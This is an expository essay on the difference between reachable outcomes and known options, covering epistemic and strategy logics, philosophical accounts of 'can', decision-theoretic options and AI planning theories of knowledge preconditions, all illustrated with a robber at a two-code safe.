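# When a reachable option is available: knowledge preconditions, uniform strategies and logics of knowing how

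## What is the difference between a reachable outcome and a known option?

In logic, computer science and the philosophy of action, an agent's options are the things it can choose to bring about. An agent can be physically able to produce an outcome but unable to choose it, because it does not know which of its actions would produce it. In the usual example, a banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. A robber who has not seen the code enters the vault, where he may type one digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks him in the vault. He is able to type either digit, but he cannot choose to open the safe because he does not know which digit is right.

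In *Beyond knowing that*, Wang (2016) credits the computer scientists Robert Moore and John McCarthy with the pioneering work in the late 1970s on how knowledge and ability interact in artificial intelligence. Logicians have since built models that let us state exactly what the robber has and lacks.

### A model with five states

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes draw the scenario as a graph, adapting an example by the logician Schobbens. Each point is a state, which describes everything the model tracks at one moment. The five states are *start*, *code 0*, *code 1*, *open* and *jailed*. Arrows lead from one state to another and are labelled with what the banker and the robber do. From *start*, the banker's choice leads to *code 0* or *code 1* while the robber waits. From *code 0*, typing 0 leads to *open* and typing 1 leads to *jailed*. From *code 1*, the reverse happens.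 No arrow leads out of *open* or *jailed*. A dashed line joins *code 0* and *code 1* because the vault looks the same to the robber in both.

An action in this model is a named move, such as "type 0". Jamroga and Ågotnes give actions no structure beyond their names, so "type the right digit" is not an action in the model. The phrase refers to typing 0 in one state and typing 1 in the other, and someone who does not know the state cannot tell which digit to type.

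An outcome is reachable if the agent can physically perform some sequence of actions that would bring it about. The open safe is reachable from *code 0* by typing 0 and from *code 1* by typing 1. This definition does not refer to the robber's information.

His information enters through the dashed line. Two situations are indistinguishable for an agent when its information does not allow it to tell them apart, and the standard definition of knowledge builds on this relation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets it out, an agent knows a statement at a state when the statement is true at every state the agent cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, where K stands for "knows", r for the robber, φ for any statement and ~ for "looks the same to":

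K_r φ is true at q if and only if φ is true at every state q′ with q ~_r q′.

Suppose the banker has set 0. The robber knows that the banker has set a code, since that is true in both states, but he does not know that the code is 0, since that is false in *code 1*. Even if he feels sure on a hunch that the code is 0, he does not know it in this sense, because everything he has seen fits the other code equally well.

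The definition is also demanding because most models in this field treat indistinguishability as an equivalence relation. This means that every state is indistinguishable from itself, that if A is indistinguishable from B then B is indistinguishable from A, and that if B is also indistinguishable from C then so is A. It follows that an agent who does not know something always knows that it does not know it. This fits the robber, who is aware of his problem. But it is controversial as a general principle about knowledge, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded much of the subject, rejected it.

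A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To see what a strategy achieves, Jamroga and Ågotnes collect every path through the graph that could result when the agent follows the rule and everyone else does whatever they like. The strategy guarantees a goal if every one of those paths reaches it. The robber has two possible actions in each of two states, which makes four strategies:

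| Digit typed in *code 0* | Digit typed in *code 1* | Result if the code is 0 | Result if the code is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | open | open |
| 0 | 0 | open | jailed |
| 1 | 1 | jailed | open |
| 1 | 0 | jailed | jailed |

The strategy in the top row guarantees an open safe. It allows only two paths from *start*, one through each code, and both end in *open*. A logic that accepts any rule from states to actions as a strategy will therefore count the robber as able to rob the bank. Jamroga and Ågotnes found this result in an early system that combined a logic of strategies with a logic of knowledge. In that system, it was also true that the robber *knew* he could open the safe. But he cannot follow the rule in the top row without seeing the code. A uniform strategy must assign the same action to states he cannot tell apart. Only the two middle rows do this, and neither guarantees success.

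A guarantee is a strict standard. If the banker picks the code by tossing a coin, a robber who always types 0 opens the safe half the time. With a random five-digit code, one fixed guess succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Neither guess guarantees success, so the definition treats them the same despite the difference in odds. Reachability also ignores the length of the code, but the outcome is always reachable because some sequence of keystrokes opens the safe.

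### The order of the quantifiers

The difference between the robber's position and the banker's comes down to the order of two phrases. Compare "for each code there is a digit that opens the safe" with "there is a digit that opens the safe whatever the code". In symbols:

∀c ∃d Opens(d, c)

∃d ∀c Opens(d, c)

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The letter c ranges over the two codes and d over the two digits, and Opens(d, c) means that typing d opens the safe when the code is c. The upper formula is true because the digit is chosen after the code and can depend on it, so 0 can be chosen for code 0 and 1 for code 1. The lower formula is false because the digit is chosen first and has to work for both codes, which neither digit does.

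Knowledge brings in the same contrast, because K is itself a "for every" that ranges over the states the agent cannot tell apart. Write Opens(d) for the statement that typing d opens the safe, which is true or false depending on the state. Three conditions then come apart:

- ∃d Opens(d): some digit opens the safe.
- K_r ∃d Opens(d): the robber knows that some digit opens the safe.
- ∃d K_r Opens(d): there is a digit that the robber knows opens the safe.

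The condition with ∃ before K implies the one with K before ∃, which implies the plain condition because whatever an agent knows is true. Neither implication holds in reverse. The robber meets the plain condition, so the open safe is a reachable outcome. He also knows that he meets it, since a right digit exists under either code. But there is no particular digit that he knows works, so opening the safe is not a known option for him.

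Hintikka used the same contrast to analyse knowing who someone is. Wang's survey gives the example of a detective, with M(x, b) meaning that x murdered b. K∃x M(x, b) means that the detective knows somebody murdered b, and ∃x K M(x, b) means that the detective knows who did it. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*, and the same labels apply to strategies. In a game in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), one player, like the robber, knows that a winning move exists but not which move it is.

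Hintikka added that knowing a true answer under some description does not always amount to knowing who. If someone asks who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" is correct but doesn't help. The robber has an answer of this sort, since he knows that the digit the banker chose will open the safe. The formulas above exclude it only because d ranges over the named actions "type 0" and "type 1", and because, by assumption, the robber can carry out any action whose name he knows. If the keys had no labels, knowing that the code is 0 would not be enough for him to open the safe.

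If the robber glimpses the code, the dashed line disappears and every arrow stays where it was. His reachable outcomes don't change, but he gains a known option. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) classes the actions an agent can execute as ontic information and what the agent can tell apart as epistemic information. In *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga (2015) gives a version in which a wrong digit sets off an alarm instead of shutting the door. The robber has every physical capability he needs but lacks a "soft" resource, the knowledge of which action to use. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) similarly describes a woman at a combination lock who has the skill and opportunity to open it but lacks the information.

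An option is available, in the sense that matters for choice, if the agent can choose to bring it about. It is disputed whether this requires a known option or only a reachable outcome.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The robber does not know which state he is in. Agents may also not know what their actions do, that some action exists, or what follows from what they already know. The standard model, with its states, arrows and indistinguishability relation, represents some of these kinds of ignorance better than others.

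The model represents ignorance of the current state, which can include more than hidden codes. A player may also not know how another player behaves, and this affects what she can learn from watching. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), a player who knows another player's strategy can infer which card the other player holds from her action, while someone who doesn't know the strategy can't infer this from the same action. Similarly, a robber who knew that the banker always sets the code to 1 on Tuesdays would know the code whenever he knew it was Tuesday.

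The same model can also represent ignorance of what actions do. Suppose the robber knows that the code is 0 but doesn't know whether the keypad's two keys are wired the wrong way round. One state now stands for normal wiring, where typing 0 opens the safe, and another for crossed wiring, where typing 0 locks him in. The graph is the same as before, with new labels. However, whoever builds the model must list in advance every way the actions might work. With ten buttons, each of which might either open the lock or jam it, there are already 2^10, or 1,024, cases.

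An agent can sometimes overcome this ignorance by experimenting. Researchers often study how with Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which each action leads to the next state with a certain probability and earns a reward. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, describe a learning algorithm called RMAX, which starts with a list of all the actions and finds out by repeated trials what each one does. It learns to do nearly as well as the best policy, where each policy is scored by the average reward it earns from its worst starting state. In the vault example that state is jail, which nobody leaves, so the guarantee is empty, and trial and error helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

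It is harder to model an agent who doesn't know that an action exists. Suppose a release lever behind a panel in the vault opens the safe whatever the code, and the robber has never heard of such levers. If the model includes the lever among his actions, pulling it opens the safe in both *code 0* and *code 1*. By the definition of knowledge, he then knows that pulling it works, so the lever is a known option even though he has never thought of it. If the model leaves the lever out, it omits a way of opening the safe that he is physically able to use. Neither version describes a robber who could pull the lever but is unaware of it. This gap arises because Jamroga and Ågotnes explicitly assume that agents know which actions are open to them, and so require the same actions in any two states an agent cannot tell apart. Jamroga's reason is that if the choices differed, the agent could tell the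 states apart by looking at its choices.

Halpern and colleagues fill the gap by listing two sets of actions for each state, those the agent can perform and the smaller set it is aware of. A policy may use only actions the agent is aware of. The agent also has an "explore" action, which may turn up a new action with a probability that depends on how many remain undiscovered and how long the search has gone on. When someone feels for the power button on an unfamiliar phone, each failure leaves less surface to check, so the chance of success goes up. When a mathematician looks for a proof, long failure suggests that there may be no proof, so the chance goes down. These probabilities determine whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible. If they are too low, it never will; if they are somewhat higher, it may need exponential time; if they are high enough, polynomial time suffices.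 When they are too low, the agent fails to learn even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action is worth.

The remaining case is a conclusion the agent has not drawn. Suppose the banker leaves a truthful note: "The code is 0 if 8,051 is a prime number, and 1 if it is not." The robber reads it, understands it and has good reason to believe it. Since 8,051 is 83 times 97, the code is 1, and no possible state fits both the note and the code 0. After he has read the note, the model therefore contains a single state, in which he knows that typing 1 opens the safe. A real robber with ten seconds to spare would still be guessing. The model gets this wrong because it defines knowledge so that an agent who knows a statement also knows everything that follows from it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and it is not easy to fix. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell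 on Logical Omniscience*, examines three well-known responses and concludes that Hintikka's two fail. The third, by Cresswell, can be amended, but Jago argues that it then amounts to treating knowledge as a stock of sentences, an approach that defenders of possible worlds have often criticised.

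## Does ignorance take an option away?

The robber can type either digit, and one of them opens the safe, but he does not know which. Philosophers disagree about whether he has the option of opening it. They have argued about this in debates over what "can" means, what decision theory should count as an option, and what morality can demand of people who don't know enough.

### What "can" means

On the standard account of "can", which David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer made influential in the 1970s, a person can do something if she does it in at least one accessible possible world. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. It is accessible if it matches the actual world in the facts the speakers hold fixed, such as the person's strength and surroundings. The account works well for "hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the local soil and climate are compatible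 with their growing.

On the standard account, a person can do something if and only if she does it in some accessible world. This works badly for Maisy, the woman at the combination lock in Schwarz's paper, who doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, so she dials it in some accessible world. But in that world she also opens the safe, so the account implies that she can open it, and most people would say that she can't. Changing which worlds are accessible doesn't seem to help, because excluding the worlds where she opens the safe also excludes the worlds where she dials the number. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed instead that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. This usually gives the expected answer about Maisy, but it fails if 448-961-5237 happens to be the first number she would try, because she would then open the safe only by luck.

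Schwarz concludes that "can" has two readings. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because she can do something that would in fact open it. She can't open it *transparently*, which roughly means that she can't open it just by deciding to. Schwarz's first version of the definitions comes to this:

- A person can do something effectively if she could form an intention that would cause her to do it.
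- She can do it transparently if there is such an intention and she knows that it would have this result, provided that the act is under her control at all.

In the definition of transparent ability, "there is" comes before "knows", as in the condition ∃d K_r Opens(d) that the robber fails to meet. The proviso covers people who are wrong about whether they can do something but would know how to go about it. For example, Dotty is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can open it, and she would know what to do if someone told her she could. If there were three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong door locked that one too, she could get out only by luck. Transparent ability doesn't require general skill. Schwarz thinks that a hopeless darts player can hit the bullseye, even in the transparent sense, once a time-traveller has told her that her next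 dart will hit it if she throws it.

In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) bring in knowledge at a different point, when they define which actions are "practically available" to a person. On their account, she can do something if there is a practically available action that would result in her doing it if she tried that action. As a rule, an action is practically available if she could reasonably choose it in order to reach the goal or avoid it, which requires her to know that it is a way of doing so. Their test case is Lizzie, who has one attempt at a panel of 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. Suppose it is button 7. Lizzie doesn't know this, so pressing button 7 is not practically available to her as a way of winning. "Winning the prize" is practically available, since she knows trivially that winning is a way to win. But there is no definite answer to whether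 she would win if she tried, so "Lizzie can win the prize" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "Lizzie can press button 7" is true, because she knows how to do that.

They also allow an objective reading, which takes into account all the relevant facts, not only those the agent knows. A bystander can truthfully say that Lizzie can win, since she only has to press button 7. So in the objective sense, Maisy can open the safe. In the subjective sense, it is not definitely true that she can, and with ten billion possible combinations it is very close to false.

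Mandelkern and colleagues model these readings on the subjective and objective readings of "ought", and Schwarz objects that the comparison fails. An if-clause can make a subjective "ought" true. For example, "if the code is 0, the robber ought to type 0" is true even though he doesn't know the code. But "If the combination is 448-961-5237, Maisy can open the safe" sounds just as false as "Maisy can open the safe". This objection relies on judgements about how sentences sound, which are not very stable here. Schwarz admits to being more inclined to call sentences like "Maisy can open the safe" true after thinking about them for longer.

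The best argument that ignorance removes an ability is that people use "can" to tell each other what is within their control. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Lizzie in a falling plane, where one of 100 buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. If Lizzie answers "I can!" without knowing which button to press, the crew will rightly hold it against her when they find out, because she assured them that the autopilot was within her control when it wasn't.

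The opposing argument is that Lizzie can press button 1, button 2, and so on up to 100. One of these is the winning button, so she can press the winning button, and therefore she can win. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that someone who had called her unable to win could reasonably take it back on hearing this. Lewis, in notes published after his death, defined ability without any knowledge condition. As Kearl and Wallace explain his definition in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, a person is able to do something if some basic action, such as moving a hand, would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. Nothing stops Maisy from moving her fingers in the right order, so on this definition she is able to open the safe.

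Kearl and Wallace also describe a woman whose phobia of red candy is so strong that she can't even try to take a piece. Her therapist has misled her, so for all she knows, she has no such phobia. It is then reasonable for her to settle on taking a piece, but she still can't do it. So a person can't gain an ability just by having a reasonable view of their situation, even if ignorance can remove one.

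It also sounds odd to say outright that someone lacks an ability when they might succeed by luck. Santorio points out in *Ability as Dependence Modality* that "Ava is not able to hit the target on this throw" is an odd thing to say about a beginner who might hit it by fluke. "Maisy is not able to open the safe" sounds much better, perhaps because her one in ten billion chance of opening it is so easy to ignore.

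The distinction between two kinds of ability is older than these papers. Alvin Goldman separated an epistemic from a non-epistemic sense of ability in 1970, and in 2003 Alfred Mele distinguished a simple ability, which even a lucky success shows, from an ability to do something intentionally. In 1976 Anthony Kenny used a pack of cards to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility. You can draw a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, but you can't draw a red one at will, nor a black one. If "can" meant "does in some accessible world", you would have to be able to do at least one of them. Schwarz replies that a transparent ability to do one thing or another need not include a transparent ability to do either. Likewise, the robber can be sure that typing a digit will either open the safe or lock him in, but he can't choose which.

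Must someone who knows how to do something also be able to do it? Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, discusses an imaginary Rachmaninov who has permanently injured a finger. He remembers how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto but can no longer play it. It seems right that he still knows how. But if he has a concert tour in a month and is failing to work out how to play the piece with his uninjured fingers, it seems right that he doesn't know how. If he eventually succeeded, we would say he had relearned it.

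Boylan holds that knowing how is, very roughly, knowing the answer to a question about one's abilities. The question may be about the abilities one has or the abilities one could have had, and Boylan infers that "knows how" entails ability on the first reading but not on the second. A robber who has seen the code to a safe but broken both his hands knows how to open it only on the second reading. A robber with good hands who hasn't seen the code doesn't know how to open it on either reading.

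Boylan also holds that knowing how can be indeterminate. If a player hits the dartboard half the time, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she knows how to hit it. This may not carry over to the safe. The robber would also succeed half the time, but it seems clear that he does not know how to open it. Lacking a fact may affect knowing how differently from having only moderate skill.

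### What goes on the list of options

Decision theory can't recommend anything until someone has listed the options. Given a list, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes O_i, each weighted by the probability that the agent gives it on the assumption that A:

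EU(A) = Σ_i P(O_i | A) × U(O_i)

Suppose the robber can also walk out of the vault. He values an open safe at 100, walking out at 0 and getting locked in at −1,000, and he thinks the two codes are equally likely.

| Candidate option | Probability that the safe opens | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | 1 | 100 |
| Type 0 | 1/2 | −450 |
| Type 1 | 1/2 | −450 |
| Walk out | 0 | 0 |

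"Open the safe" scores 100 because, assuming he opens it, he has no chance of getting locked in. If opening the safe is listed as an option, the rule recommends it, which doesn't help him. Otherwise, the rule recommends walking out.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, finds the same fault in the case of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is in fact able to ford it, and getting across would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. The expected utility of fording the creek leaves out the risk of trying and failing. Hedden therefore proposes three conditions on anything that counts as an option for an agent:

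- The agent is able to do it.
- The agent believes that she is able to do it.
- Any other agent with the same beliefs and desires has it as an option too.

The argument for the last condition compares Jane with Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires and stands at a similar creek, but can't get across it. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to turn back, but neither could tell which applied to her. If both turned back, it would be strange to criticise only Jane. And we wouldn't expect two rational people in the same state of mind to do different things. Hedden's "ought" is the subjective one, which depends on how the agent takes the world to be. It is meant to guide, assess and predict what people do, and it can't do this if the options depend on facts the agent has no access to.

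Hedden concludes that an agent's options are decisions. Jane's ability to ford the creek depends on the water, but according to Hedden, her ability to decide to try depends only on what is in her mind. In a doctoral thesis, Mullen (2018) defends the similar view that options are typically decisions the agent is certain she can make.

On Hedden's view, the robber's options include deciding to type 0, deciding to type 1 and deciding to walk out. Whether they also include deciding to open the safe depends on what it takes to make a decision. One theory Hedden considers is Michael Bratman's, on which you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would fail. The robber has an even chance, so he doesn't believe it would fail and can decide to open the safe. Maisy, with her ten billion combinations, presumably can't. Adding this decision to the robber's options does no harm, because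 he would still have to guess after making it, so its expected utility is −450 and not 100.

Hedden attributes to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis the view that an option is anything the agent can bring about. *What are our options? (again)*, a blog post, rejects this attribution but agrees that turning on a light by pressing an unreliable button should not count as an option. Jeffrey's later wording supports the post, since it describes an option as something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. That definition would already exclude opening the safe from the robber's options.

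Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's conditions can't all hold. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who will be killed a microsecond later by a bus they haven't seen. Even making a decision takes longer than that, so this second person can't do anything and, by the ability condition, has no options. If people in the same mental state always have the same options, the first person has none either, and so nobody ever has any. Koon drops the condition about mental states and keeps the ability condition, because without it a theory could require us to do something impossible, such as cure cancer last Tuesday.

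Hedden has said in a different context that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide. Koon replies that this doesn't address the problem, which is that people would have no options at all, not that they fall short of perfect rationality. Hedden could perhaps define options over a short period instead of at an instant, but the double might die during that period too.

Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements the agent can consciously control, including movements of the mind, over a short interval. For the robber, one option is to press the 0 key with a particular finger. If the code is 0, that movement will open the safe. But Koon leaves the ranking of options to decision theory, which uses the robber's own probabilities, so the movement still scores −450 and he should still walk out. Hedden describes the robber's options differently but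 also advises him to walk out.

Koon's argument shows that an agent's information is not enough to settle her options, but it doesn't show that the information is irrelevant to them. Koon prefers small movements to actions like fording a creek partly because people are seldom wrong about which small movements they can make. In place of Hedden's belief condition, Koon would prefer one requiring that the agent ought, given her evidence, to believe that she can do the thing. Hedden later gave up the belief condition, and Koon notes that without it, someone who is able to walk a tightrope across a canyon, but isn't sure of it, might deserve blame for sensibly staying off. "Cross by the tightrope" has the same flaw as "open the safe", because its expected utility leaves out the possibility of falling, while the expected utility of "step onto the rope" includes it.

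### Is anyone obliged to beat Karpov?

In ethics, the dispute involves the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses it against the view that you ought to do whatever would in fact have the best consequences. Suppose something important depends on an ordinary player beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion. She is able to play any legal sequence of moves, and at least one would win the game, but she can't beat him, and nobody would say that she was obliged to. Howard-Snyder argues that we are in the same position with the consequences of our actions. We are able to carry out the course of action that would turn out best, but we don't know which it is. Howard-Snyder concludes that we can't produce the best consequences, so a theory that requires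 us to do so is false.

Chess players can see the whole position, so she lacks only knowledge of what follows from it, as with the robber and the number 8,051. But Howard-Snyder's argument would apply equally to someone who lacked a fact. It requires a sense of "can" in which choosing to do something makes it at least very likely that you will do it. Qizilbash (1999), in a comment on *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, thinks this is too weak and that the choice must ensure the result. A robber who had overheard the code and was 95% sure of it could arguably open the safe by Howard-Snyder's standard but not by Qizilbash's. The original robber has only an even chance of opening it, so he can't by either standard.

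Erik Carlson, whose safe example Schwarz borrowed, made two replies. One is that you can open the safe, because you can dial 448-961-5237 and doing so would open it. Eric Wiland's examples make this hard to accept as an account of the "can" that matters for obligation. You can type any sequence of letters, and some sequence is an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If that meant you could write the article, ordinary morality would surely require you to write it. Since morality doesn't require this, you can't write the article in the relevant sense.

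Carlson's other reply, which is more persuasive, is that objective consequentialism can require you to dial 448-961-5237 instead of requiring you to "produce the best consequences". You can dial that number, and doing so would produce the best consequences. Qizilbash likewise considers the chief defence of the theory to be a version that applies only to actions we can perform, but argues that other problems with "ought implies can" discredit this version too. Howard-Snyder worries that such a version leaves a huge list of unrelated duties, in which one person must play a certain chess move, another must dial a certain number, and someone else must take two steps to the left.

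Andrić criticises Carlson's objections and defends the theory's compatibility with "ought implies can". The list of duties is less arbitrary than it looks if we separate what the theory requires from why it requires it. The theory requires the player to make particular moves because those moves have the best consequences, so producing the best consequences is not a further duty that she is unable to carry out.

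I think this answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't make the theory easier to act on. Maisy's duty is to dial 448-961-5237, and she can't learn that from the theory. Schwarz's point about advice explains why this seems unsatisfactory. Someone who knows the combination could sensibly tell Maisy to dial that number. Telling her to open the safe would be pointless, however much good opening it would do, and we wouldn't blame her for leaving it shut.

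### Which disagreements matter for action

Much of the argument about "can" is verbal. Schwarz, Mandelkern and colleagues, and a follower of Lewis can agree about what Maisy's fingers can do, what she knows, what would happen if she dialled each number, and that she needs to hear the number. They disagree about whether "Maisy can open the safe" is true, false or indeterminate, and on which readings. Carlson's first reply is partly verbal too, since someone can grant it and still say that this kind of ability creates no obligation. The wording has consequences when other people rely on it, as the crew relied on Lizzie, or when philosophers measure a person's freedom by counting what she can do.

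The list of options affects what an agent should do, as the difference between 100 and −450 showed. The same danger arises with obligations. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) discusses a standard case in which you know that, to save the most lives, you objectively ought to block shaft A of a mine or objectively ought to block shaft B, but you don't know which. Suppose ten miners are all in one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, so you should block neither.

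*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* rejects the inference from "you ought to block A or you ought to block B" to "you ought to block a shaft", because you might block the wrong one. The argument that Lizzie can win takes a similar step from particular buttons to "the winning button". For "can", the result may be only a disagreement about words, but acting on the inference about "ought" could kill ten people.

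Ignoring a reachable outcome just because the agent can't yet choose it would also be a mistake. If the robber could learn the code first, he would get 100 whichever code it was, instead of the 0 he gets by walking out, so it would be worth giving up anything less than 100 to learn it. He has that reason to look for the code only because he is physically able to open the safe.

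## What must an agent know to carry out a plan?

To open the safe by typing its code, the robber has to be standing at the keypad, which is a physical precondition of his plan. He also has to know the code, which is a knowledge precondition.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a definition of "can" that leaves out knowledge. They treat the world as a set of machines that send each other signals. A machine can bring about a result if, once its outgoing signals are disconnected, some sequence of signals sent from the same point would bring about that result. This is close to the definition of a reachable outcome, and they thought it roughly right for a program choosing between actions.

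When McCarthy and Hayes applied the definition to people, the answers depended on where they made the cut. If we cut at the joints and allow any sequence of joint movements, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence would carry him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. They also imagined a cut behind an "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the part of the brain that stores his knowledge. With this cut, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, although he can dial those particular digits. They concluded that no single cut is best.

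They then tried to write knowledge into the rules for opening a safe. The rule for a safe with a key says that the person must have the key. A combination can't work the same way, because it isn't clear what it would mean to "have" the number 34125. They therefore introduced a function for a person's *idea* of the combination. "Dial the combination" is not a feasible strategy for someone who may not know it, but "dial what you take to be the combination" is. The person knows the combination if the two are equal:

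idea-of-combination(person, safe, situation) = combination(safe)

This works for safes, but telephone numbers need their own function, as does every other subject. A general "idea of" function would give false results in their formal language, which lets us replace any expression with another that refers to the same thing. Suppose John's number is 321-7580. Anyone who can read digits has a correct idea of the number 321-7580. If we replace "the number 321-7580" with "John's number", it follows that anyone who can read digits knows John's number.

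### Knowing which action a description picks out

Robert Moore replaced these special functions with one general principle: an agent can carry out a described action only if it knows which action the description picks out. He published a first version in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977). The version described here comes from Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*.

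A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Dial 34125" is a rigid designator of an action, but "dial the combination" is not, because the action it refers to depends on what the combination is. An agent knows which action "dial the combination" refers to if there is a rigid designator, such as "dial 34125", that it knows refers to the same action. Moore compares rigid designators of actions to programs written in a language that the computer can run.

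In the simplest case, the robber r can open the safe by dialling the combination if

∃x K_r (x = dial the combination ∧ Res(x, the safe is open)).

Res(x, P) means that it is possible to do x and that P would be true afterwards. The formula means that there is a particular action which the robber knows to be dialling the combination and knows would open the safe. Since ∃ comes before K, this is *de re* knowledge of an action.

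The same principle covers actions that don't seem to need any special knowledge. An agent that knows which digits to dial, and on which safe, knows everything it needs for dialling. But to put block B on block C, it has to know where the blocks are as well as which blocks they are. Moore doesn't add a separate rule for this, because he defines the action as moving the hand to B's location, grasping, moving the hand to the top of C and letting go. An agent that doesn't know those locations doesn't know which movements to make.

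### Plans with several steps

Moore builds complex plans from sequences, conditionals and loops. In a sequence, each description refers to whatever fits it in the situation where the agent carries out that step. If the plan is to put the top block of a stack on the table twice, "the top block" refers to a different block the second time.

An agent that doesn't know whether the code is 0 doesn't know which action a conditional such as "if the code is 0, type 0; otherwise type 1" describes. Moore's earlier work needed a separate rule that the agent must know whether the condition is true. In the 1985 theory, this requirement follows from the general principle. The principle also allows an exception when both branches contain the same action, because the agent can then carry out the conditional without knowing anything about the condition.

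A loop is a conditional that refers back to itself:

while P, do A = if P, do A and then "while P, do A"; otherwise do nothing.

To follow it, the agent must know at each round whether P is still true.

It would be too strict to require the agent to know every step before it starts, because it may learn what to do on the way. Moore therefore says that an agent can also achieve a goal by following a plan if there is a first action x and a remaining plan such that:

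- the agent knows that doing x and then the remaining plan amounts to carrying out the whole plan;
- the agent knows that after doing x, it will be able to achieve the goal by the remaining plan.

Suppose the code is again either 0 or 1, and the robber finds the banker's folded note of it. He plans to read the note and then type the code. He doesn't meet the condition for the simplest case, because his plan means reading the note and typing 0 if the code is 0, but reading the note and typing 1 if the code is 1.

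The rule for longer plans gives a different result. The first action is reading the note, and the remaining plan is "dial the code". If the code is 0, the note shows a 0. After reading it, the robber can rule out every situation in which the code is 1, so he knows that dialling the code means typing 0 and that this will open the safe. If the code is 1, he will know the same about typing 1. Since this covers both possibilities, he knows in advance that he will be able to open the safe after reading the note. With Opens(d) used as before, the first of these formulas is true and the second is false:

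K_r Res(read the note, ∃d K_r Opens(d))

∃d K_r Res(read the note, Opens(d))

He knows that there will be a digit he knows to be right, but there is no digit he already knows will be right.

The derivation also shows that he must know where the note is, that it gives the code of this safe, and that reading it won't change the code or set off a lock. If he isn't sure that the note belongs to this safe, reading a 0 doesn't let him rule out that the code is 1. Moore makes the same point about litmus paper, which acid turns red. Someone who finds red litmus paper on a table learns nothing about a nearby solution unless she knows that the paper has been in it and what the colour means.

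Plans like this also depend on the assumption that people who know something know that they know it. Suppose the robber already knows which of two safes holds the money and will learn that safe's code from the note. To be sure of his plan, he has to know now that he will know both the right safe and its code after reading the note. Moore argues that this requires him to know that he already knows which safe is the right one.

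### Recipes, descriptions and asking other people

Moore assumes that everyone knows how to carry out ordinary procedures such as dialling. Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, developed a theory with fewer assumptions of this sort. Lochbaum, in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, restates the observations behind it:

- Agents need recipes for the actions they perform.
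- Every agent has some basic actions for which it needs no recipe.
- Agents must be able to identify the things the action involves.
- They may know an action under some descriptions only.
- They know that what they need to know for a complex action comes from what they need to know for its parts.

An agent can have one description of an action and need another. If the speech laboratory's number is 555-1234, calling the laboratory and dialling 555-1234 are the same action, but someone who knows how to dial 555-1234 may not know how to call the laboratory. Lochbaum's rules therefore apply to descriptions of actions instead of to the actions themselves. This avoids the mistake about John's telephone number, because "555-1234" and "the laboratory's number" are different descriptions of the same number.

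Which description is good enough also depends on the purpose. To post a letter to John's house you need the address, but to visit him it may be enough to know that he lives in the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Lochbaum's account allows for this but doesn't explain it, because it relies on what Lochbaum calls an oracle function to supply the right standard for each purpose.

An agent that lacks a recipe or a description can ask for it. In a recorded conversation that Lochbaum analyses, an expert tells an apprentice to remove the flywheel of an air compressor. The apprentice has no recipe, so he asks how. The expert tells him to loosen two screws and pull the wheel off. The apprentice now has a recipe, but he can't identify one of the things it mentions, because he can find only one screw. He asks where the other is, and the expert tells him that it is on the hub.

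According to *Know-How*, Morgenstern extended Moore's theory so that plans can include asking other people for information. Much as with the note, if the robber plans to ask a clerk for the code, he needs to know that the clerk knows it and will answer truthfully. Otherwise he knows how to ask, but he doesn't know that he will then be able to open the safe. To reason about such plans in general, an agent needs a theory of what people learn from each other's statements. Davis (2004) gave one that covers statements about the world, past and future events, and what anyone knows, and proved that it is consistent.

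### Rules that an agent never breaks

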